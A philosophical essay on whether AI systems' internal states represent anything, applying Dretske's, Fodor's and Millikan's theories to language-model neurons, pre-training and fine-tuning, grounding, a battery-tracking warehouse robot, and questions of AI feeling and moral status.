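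In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire argued that single neurons had been misread. One neuron in an image-recognition network fires at both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, which looks like a case of the disjunction problem. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports Cammarata's explanation that the neuron responds to a pointed, V-shaped contour. As this explanation predicts, the neuron also fires at fox faces and V-shaped flames but not, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, at a snail's shell.

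The evidence for language models is more preliminary. In 2023 Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. He now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. His estimate for the newer Qwen3-32B is roughly 90%, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. The blogger thezvi warns in *I Can See Everything* against treating this as a rise from 1.7% to 90% on a single scale.

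With 500 neurons, the sampling error is only about plus or minus four percentage points, so the main doubt is about what counts as one meaning. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks Cammarata defines this too loosely. One of Cammarata's language neurons responds to "iy", "diy" and "do it yourself", and chains of association like this can group very different things under one meaning. Nanda also worries that knowing what each neuron does on its own may not reveal what several do together.

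*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives separate evidence that neurons are a good unit for tracing causes. It reports that researchers can describe a model's computation as compactly with neurons as with features extracted from combinations of neurons, but this doesn't mean that each neuron has a single content.

A network may have more than one kind of vehicle. Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, argues that both a direction and the *distance* between two activations can carry content. On this view, a distance represents a relation between things only if the network has an operation that uses it. Language models have such an operation, because their *attention heads*, the parts that combine information from different words, compare activations. A network that compresses everything it has read into a single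 vector and never makes such comparisons might contain the same distances, but they wouldn't represent anything.

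## What the theories of Dretske, Fodor and Millikan imply for AI systems

Suppose a language model receives the sentence "Paris is in France". A pattern of activations forms in its middle layers, and later layers use it. The model then quotes hotel prices in euros and answers "France" when someone asks which country the Louvre is in. Even if probes and interventions confirmed that the pattern contributes to these answers, as they confirmed the role of the board representation in the Othello model, the pattern might be about the city, the word "Paris", or nothing.

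Writers on AI call this the *grounding problem*. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked whether anyone could learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary alone, since it defines each word only with other Chinese words. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière 2023) applies the same question to the vectors of a language model. It distinguishes five things that people call grounding. Four link a word to a sensory image, to other words, to an understanding between two speakers or to a database, but each of these needs a meaning of its own. Only the fifth, *referential grounding*, solves the problem, because it links a word to the thing itself.

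### What training rewards

Dretske's and Millikan's theories both make representation depend on a state's history, which for a language model is its training. In *pre-training*, the model predicts the next word of existing texts. The penalty, or *loss*, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next. If that word was "France" and the model gave it 10%, the loss is 2.3. If the model gave it 90%, the loss is about 0.1. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss.

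The loss does not depend on whether the texts are true. Suppose "The capital of Australia is" is followed by "Canberra" in 900 texts and by "Sydney" in 100. The average loss is lowest when the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 90% and "Sydney" 10%, and with the same texts this would hold even if Sydney were the capital.

*Fine-tuning* comes afterwards. In its best-known form, people pick the better of two answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and an algorithm adjusts the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly.

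Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), argue that training is the kind of selection these theories need. Weights that reduce the loss tend to stay, much as traits that raise fitness do. They see no reason why it should matter that changes to the weights, unlike mutations, aren't random. It shouldn't matter to Dretske or Millikan, since both already let learning give a state its function. According to *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), Shea also includes learning from feedback among the processes that can do this. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) points out that a theory that relied on evolutionary history alone would struggle with artificial networks.

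### Dretske: certain about the text, likely about the map

The Paris example is too easy a test of Dretske's definition. Paris is certain to be in France given any state, so even a sunburn would indicate that it is. A fair test needs facts that vary. Suppose people type 1,000 prompts of the form "X is in Y", and each pair of names produces a different state. Of these prompts, 970 are true and the rest are slips, jokes or fiction. Given the state, it is certain that the text paired the two names, but only 97% likely that the first place is in the second. Dretske's definition requires certainty, so the state carries information about the text but not about where the places are.

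A defender could treat the honesty of writers as a channel condition, like sound wiring in a fuel gauge, in which case the state would also indicate geography. Anyone who learned where Paris is from an atlas relies on the same condition. Goldstein and Levinstein note that some later theorists require only that a state make a fact more probable. They cite work by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who applied linear probes to the activations that place names produce in Llama-2 and recovered a recognisable map of the world, although the model had learned only from text. Those activations carry information about the world in the looser sense, but this is just a correlation, which Dretske never thought was enough.

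The state also needs the function of carrying this information, and Dretske doubted that computers had states with such functions of their own. In *Machines and the Mental*, a 1985 lecture, he argued that a computer doesn't really add. Its symbols stand for numbers to the people who use it, but what the symbols stand for makes no difference to how the machine manipulates them. To think, a machine would need states whose meaning didn't depend on an interpreter and helped explain what the machine does.

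A language model is a harder case than an adding machine, because nobody assigned functions to its internal states. Engineers chose the loss function, but training determined which patterns would lower it. Similarly, a guide dog trainer decides to reward a dog for stopping at kerbs, but it doesn't follow that the dog's perception of a kerb gets its content from the trainer.

It is less clear what the model's state acquires the function of indicating. In Rupert's barn only cows gave milk, so learning recruited the brain state for its connection with cows. In pre-training, the model is rewarded whenever it predicts the next word of a text correctly. Predicting "Spain" is rewarded in a novel that puts Paris on the Spanish coast, just as predicting "France" is rewarded in an atlas. So training recruits the pattern for its connection with how texts continue, and after pre-training alone the pattern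 represents something like *this text treats Paris as French*. This content doesn't depend on an interpreter, and it explains what the pattern does, which is more than Dretske granted the adding machine, but it is content about text.

### Fodor: from dogs to DOG by way of owners

Fodor's conditions concern a model's present dispositions, so training matters only because it produced them. Let DOG be the pattern that forms when a model reads about dogs.

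1. *It is a law that dogs cause DOGs.* A dog limps, its owner types "my dog is limping" into a chatbot, and DOG occurs. The chain is long, but Fodor's laws hold only other things being equal, and Goldstein and Levinstein see no reason why a causal theory should exclude long chains.
2. *Dogs have actually caused some DOGs.* The limping dog did.
3. *Other things have too.* Someone sees a fox at dusk and types "there's a stray dog in my garden".
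4. *The other links depend on the link from dogs, but not the reverse.* Foxes lead people to type "dog" only because they look like dogs, so the dependence is the same as in a person who mistakes a fox for a dog.

So far DOG means *dog*, but the word "dog" is a closer cause of DOGs than the animal is. If the word stopped causing DOGs, the limping dog would no longer cause one by that route. If English speakers renamed the animal, the old word would still cause DOGs. The causal link from dogs to DOGs therefore depends on the link from the word, but not the reverse, so on Fodor's conditions DOG means the word "dog".

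Fodor's defence in the human case, that no single pattern on the retina is essential, carries over fairly well to language models. "Puppy", "hound" and "it barked at the postman" can all lead to DOG. Goldstein and Levinstein describe research on Claude 3.5 Haiku in which the same core features responded to a concept in English, French and Chinese. So DOG doesn't mean one English word. It might still mean *any of the texts that lead to it*, but the same objection applies to a person's thought, which might mean *any of the stimuli that lead to it*.

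It is also worse off in that dogs cause owners to type "dog" only because the owners already think about dogs and know the word. Fodor can reply, as he did to the charge of circularity, that the mechanism behind a dependence doesn't matter as long as the conditions are stated without mentioning meanings, as these are. But dogs affect DOG only through somebody else's thoughts about them, which matters to anyone looking for underived meaning.

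The name "Paris" raises a further difficulty because there is also a Paris in Texas. People there write "Paris" and would still do so if the French city changed its name, so neither city's link to the word depends on the other's. A state that responded to the name alone would have neither city as its content. Models partly avoid this problem because "Paris" next to "Louvre" can produce a different state from "Paris" next to "Dallas".

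Fodor also held that the content of a whole thought comes from its parts and how they combine. In a model, the relation between a capital and its country may correspond to a direction. Suppose the vectors are (3, 5) for Paris, (1, 4) for France, (7, 2) for Tokyo and (5, 1) for Japan. Subtracting the country from the capital gives (2, 1) both times. Goldstein and Levinstein count such structure in favour of representation but concede that it can't determine what the vectors refer to. If someone reinterpreted the Paris and France vectors as Tokyo and Japan, and vice versa, the subtraction would give the same result.

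### Millikan: one layer produces and another consumes

On Millikan's theory, the earlier layers that form the Paris pattern are its producer, and the later layers that use it to choose words are its consumer. Training adjusts both together so that each suits the other. *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, a talk abstract from Umeå University, begins such an analysis with Word2Vec, an early program for turning words into vectors.

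The benefit here is a lower loss. Millikan asks what had to be true, when the later layers lowered the loss, for the usual explanation of their success to apply. The short explanation is that the text went on to treat Paris as French. A longer one adds that the writers believed Paris was in France, and that they believed this because it is true.

Coelho Mollo and Millière give a reason for preferring the longer explanation. They distinguish a model's *proximate* function, predicting the next word, from *ultimate* functions that it may serve by doing so. There are far more ways to write about the world than states of the world to write about. If there are 1,000 cities and 200 phrasings that mention a city's country, memorising every combination takes 200,000 entries, while storing each city's country and each phrasing once takes 1,200. Training therefore favours internal states that track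 whatever in the world the texts depend on. Coelho Mollo and Millière propose this tentatively and only for limited domains, with Othello as their best case.

The argument from economy doesn't quite show that a model's entry for Paris represents the city itself. If every writer wrongly placed Paris in Belgium, "Belgium" would be the most economical entry to store and would lower the loss just as well, because the entry has to match the writers' shared belief. Bees are different, since a follower that faithfully copied a dancer's mistake would find no nectar. Othello is different too, because a list of legal moves fixes the position on the board whatever the players believe, and that may be why the best evidence comes from this game.

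### Text, belief or world

Fine-tuning changes which outputs count as successful. In Coelho Mollo and Millière's example, judges rank pairs of answers solely by truthfulness, and the algorithm makes the preferred answers more likely. States that help the model give true answers survive because they carry information about the world, so carrying that information becomes their function. A model that still makes things up can have such states, since a state can have a function without always performing it.

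*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, accepts the same kind of theory but reaches a different conclusion. It argues that the states of a pre-trained model represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs. The conditions under which a state is true depend on whether it represents the world, word statistics or human beliefs.

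| What the state represents | It encodes a myth that fills the web but that raters reject | It encodes a myth that raters share | It encodes a fact that few texts mention but raters know |
|---|---|---|---|
| What texts usually say | True | True | False |
| What people such as the raters believe | False | True | True |
| How things are | False | False | True |

The two papers differ on the middle column. When raters share a myth, they reward answers that repeat it, so a state succeeds by matching their belief rather than the facts. By Millikan's rule, this favours the conference paper. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that the raters had instructions to reward truth and made a mistake. But then the standard comes from instructions that people wrote, and the function begins to look borrowed.

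But teachers also reward children for saying what the teachers believe, and nobody concludes that what a child learns in geography is about teachers' opinions. The child will later use it to catch trains, and where those trains go doesn't depend on what the teachers believe. Similarly, some models are rewarded only when a program they write runs correctly, whatever anyone believes about it. The conference paper's conclusion therefore fits a model corrected only by raters better than one whose mistakes have consequences that don't depend on raters' opinions.

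Goldstein and Levinstein take five conditions for representation from the literature and argue that language models meet each one: their states carry information, affect behaviour, take part in recognisable reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and arose through selection. On the last condition, they show that training supplies a goal that a model can succeed or fail at meeting. This is enough for a state to have a function, but a state would also meet the condition if its function concerned only the next word. So their argument gives stronger support to the claim that models represent something than to the claim that they represent a particular thing in the world, such as Paris.

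The conference paper adds that a language model may not need states about the world to understand things. In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant instead treats the whole language model as scientists treat a climate model, and says that it represents a class of appropriate texts that its makers have defined. Such a model represents something *for its users*, so its meaning is derived, and this view is compatible with any conclusion about whether the model's internal states represent anything.

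### Inherited contact with the world

Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, thinks that Coelho Mollo and Millière apply theories of function outside the conditions in which those theories work. A frog that snaps at shadows goes hungry, so the world corrects it. Human raters correct a language model, and the connection with the world belongs to them rather than to the model. Cojocariu also distinguishes causal ancestry from causal coupling. The frog's cells are coupled to the fly, because they stop responding when it is removed. Fires are among the distant causes of a model's weights, but no fire controls what the model does now.

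He imagines settlers who take a language model to Mars. Their use of "heavy", "outside" and "storm" shifts as they get used to weak gravity and deadly air. The model keeps suggesting that they step outside for fresh air, and will do so until their writing enters its training data.

The example shows that the model is out of date, which is a way of being wrong. If the advice is bad because it misrepresents what is outside the door, the model's states have content about the outside. Cojocariu would presumably say that only the settlers who read the advice find it false. His demand for causal coupling also casts doubt on ordinary human thoughts, since nobody now alive has been causally coupled to Aristotle. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that people learn about quarks and ancient cities through books and instruments. They concede that a text-only model, unlike any person, depends on such indirect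 connections for everything.

The two camps disagree even about photographs. Cojocariu says that a photograph of a cat preserves the scene's structure without referring to the cat. Goldstein and Levinstein use a photograph of one identical twin as a clear case of representing that twin and not the other. On Dretske's terms both are partly right, because the photograph carries information about the cat, but any function it has comes from people.

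*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) states the sceptical view more bluntly, arguing that models learn patterns in what people say about the world and can't compare a sentence with the facts. This is plausible for a model that only reads text, but harder to defend for one that can run a program or move a robot arm and register what happened.

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, objects to the view that fine-tuning gives a model reference to the world. Suppose engineers fine-tune one of two identical models, but it already performs so well that none of its weights change. On this view, the fine-tuned model now refers to the world and its exact twin doesn't. Søgaard finds this absurd, especially as companies constantly copy their models. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept results of this kind. They describe a "Swamp LLM" whose random starting weights happen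 to match those of a trained model, and deny that its states represent anything.

Copying is the lesser problem, since a copied model, like a copied gene, inherits the history of its original. A model that passed its tests unchanged is a harder case, but natural selection also preserves traits without altering them. The model could have failed any of those tests, and would then have been changed. Anyone who accepts Millikan's verdict on Swampman has no new reason to object here, but critics of that verdict gain a more realistic example. Fodor's conditions don't distinguish the twin models, because both have the same dispositions.

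Søgaard holds that the names a model uses refer mainly through chains of communication, while its colour words refer more through the match between the model's internal structure and the structure of colours.

The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod doubts that fine-tuning can give a model meaning it would otherwise lack, since pre-training produces nearly all of the model's abilities and fine-tuning is marginal by comparison. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that how impressive a system is and whether its states have content are separate matters, since a simple animal may have states with content and a machine with impressive output may have none.

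Grindrod proposes that a model's words can be meaningful even if no state inside it has content. On Millikan's account of language, a word is a device that people keep reproducing because it serves speakers and hearers. If a model prints "Paris" because of how people have used the word, the printed word descends from those uses and keeps their meaning. The marks of an ant that happens to trace "Paris" in the sand have no such descent. People likewise use the names of dead people they never met, relying on others who did meet them. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) reports a related argument by Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, that a model's inputs are words with a history of use rather than bare strings.

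Grindrod's argument seems right about the words a model produces. A parrot's "Paris" may also descend from people's use of the word, but Grindrod can reply that the model, unlike the parrot, is sensitive to the reasons people had for using it. The argument doesn't show that the pattern in the model's middle layers represents anything. "Paris is in France" on a screen could be true because English speakers gave the words their meaning, even if nothing inside the machine is true or false.

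### A robot that tracks its battery

A close artificial counterpart to the artery's pressure sensors would be a circuit in a warehouse robot that measures battery voltage and sets a number in the controller. When the number falls below 20, the robot drives to its charger. If a fault makes the number 20 too high, the controller will register 35 when the charge is 15%, and the robot will keep working until it runs out of power in an aisle.

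If an engineer wired all this up, then on Dretske's theory the number misrepresents the charge, but its function comes from the engineer, as a fuel gauge's does. Suppose instead that the engineer left the number unconnected to the wheels and let the robot learn by trial and error. Trips to the charger helped only when the battery was low, so learning recruited the number to control those trips, just as it recruited the state in the barn, and the number acquired a function that nobody had assigned to it.

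What the number indicates is less definite. Cold lowers a battery's voltage, so on a freezing morning the number may fall below 20 with plenty of charge left. That is an error if the number's function is to indicate charge, but not if it is to indicate voltage. Millikan's theory favours charge, because past trips were worthwhile on account of the empty battery, not the low voltage. On Fodor's theory the number probably means neither. Cold and low charge both affect the number through the voltage, so any change in the controller that broke one link would break the other, and neither link depends asymmetrically on the other. The robot also fails his 1986 test, since charge and voltage both figure in laws.

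Shea also lists contribution to the persistence of a single system as a possible source of functions. Suppose the engineer's robot has recharged itself 200 times in a year. It is still running partly because the number tracked the charge, and on Shea's account that may give the number a function beyond the one the engineer intended.

A reader's comment on a blog post by Coelho Mollo and Millière objects that engineers also tune the simple controllers that hold an oven or a motor steady, and keep the settings that work. If that is enough for content, then content is very common. Anyone who accepts that insulin represents high blood sugar will accept this too, but others will want one of the further conditions, such as a constancy mechanism, which a robot would have if it used the temperature to correct its reading of the voltage.

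Putting a language model into such a robot need not add anything. In SayCan, a system from 2022, a language model breaks an instruction into steps and separate software moves the robot, but the robot's successes and failures never change the language model. If the model prints "my battery is low" because its prompt contains the line "battery: 15%", the internal state that produces this sentence has the same history as the one that produces "Paris is in France". Newer systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics learn from images and language together with readings of the robot's own position and movement. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some of these systems' internal states persist because they help actions succeed. If training also included the battery level, and a robot that ignored it failed its tasks, a state that indicates low charge could acquire that function in the same way.

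### Vulnerability, feeling and moral status

The robot regulates an internal condition that it needs to keep within limits, which is what Damasio thinks feelings are about. In the 2026 interview with Nautilus, he allows that an AI with a vulnerable body could develop consciousness, though of a different kind from ours. He doesn't think present robots are vulnerable in the right way. Someone can unplug them or take an axe to them, but they don't grow, age and die, and they keep working as before as long as they have electricity. He says engineers could program decay into a robot, but that nobody knows enough about robots. In 2019, he and the neuroscientist Kingson Man proposed building robots from soft, easily damaged materials, with sensors throughout, that would have to keep themselves in working order.

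The warehouse robot illustrates his point. When its battery runs flat, it stops until somebody charges it, whereas an animal that runs out of energy dies. This also weakens the appeal to persistence, because a robot with a flat battery still exists and has only stopped running.

Vulnerability doesn't help to explain how the number can misrepresent the charge, because it did so in a robot that wasn't vulnerable. Danger could give a state a function by making survival depend on it, but so can learning. Damasio's remarks are also in tension with his view that only organisms with nervous systems represent their own condition. He traces consciousness to images of the body's interior, so on that view a robot could become conscious only if its controller counted as a nervous system, and he doesn't say whether it could.

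Suppose that the number does represent low charge. To conclude that the robot's condition matters morally, someone would need at least three more premises:

1. The state represents low charge (granted).
2. A state that represents the system's own condition in this way is felt.
3. The feeling is unpleasant for the robot.
4. If something can have unpleasant feelings, its condition matters morally.

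The fourth premise is widely accepted. The second is the weakest, because on most of these theories the brainstem's record of blood pressure represents the body's condition, yet nobody feels it. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that having content doesn't entail having a mind, understanding language or being conscious. The third premise also needs separate support, since a creature might feel its condition without minding it.

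Dretske's 1995 theory makes the second premise even harder to defend, because it reserves experience for states whose function comes from evolution. A trained network has only a history of learning, so his theory, taken literally, would allow it something like beliefs about Paris or its battery but no experiences. Those who trace content to conscious experience can't start from the first premise, because they would need to know that the robot was conscious before they could say that the number represented anything in the basic sense.

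Goldstein and Levinstein mention a view of welfare on which a being is worse off when its desires go unsatisfied. On this view, a robot that wanted to recharge and couldn't would be worse off, whether or not it felt anything. They add that more may be necessary, including consciousness. Even on this view, the robot must have desires, and representing a low battery isn't the same as wanting to charge it. Desire requires stable dispositions to act for a goal, and Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether language models have these. An engineer could begin testing the warehouse robot for them by blocking the way to the charger, to see whether the robot looks for another socket or drives into the obstacle until its battery is flat.
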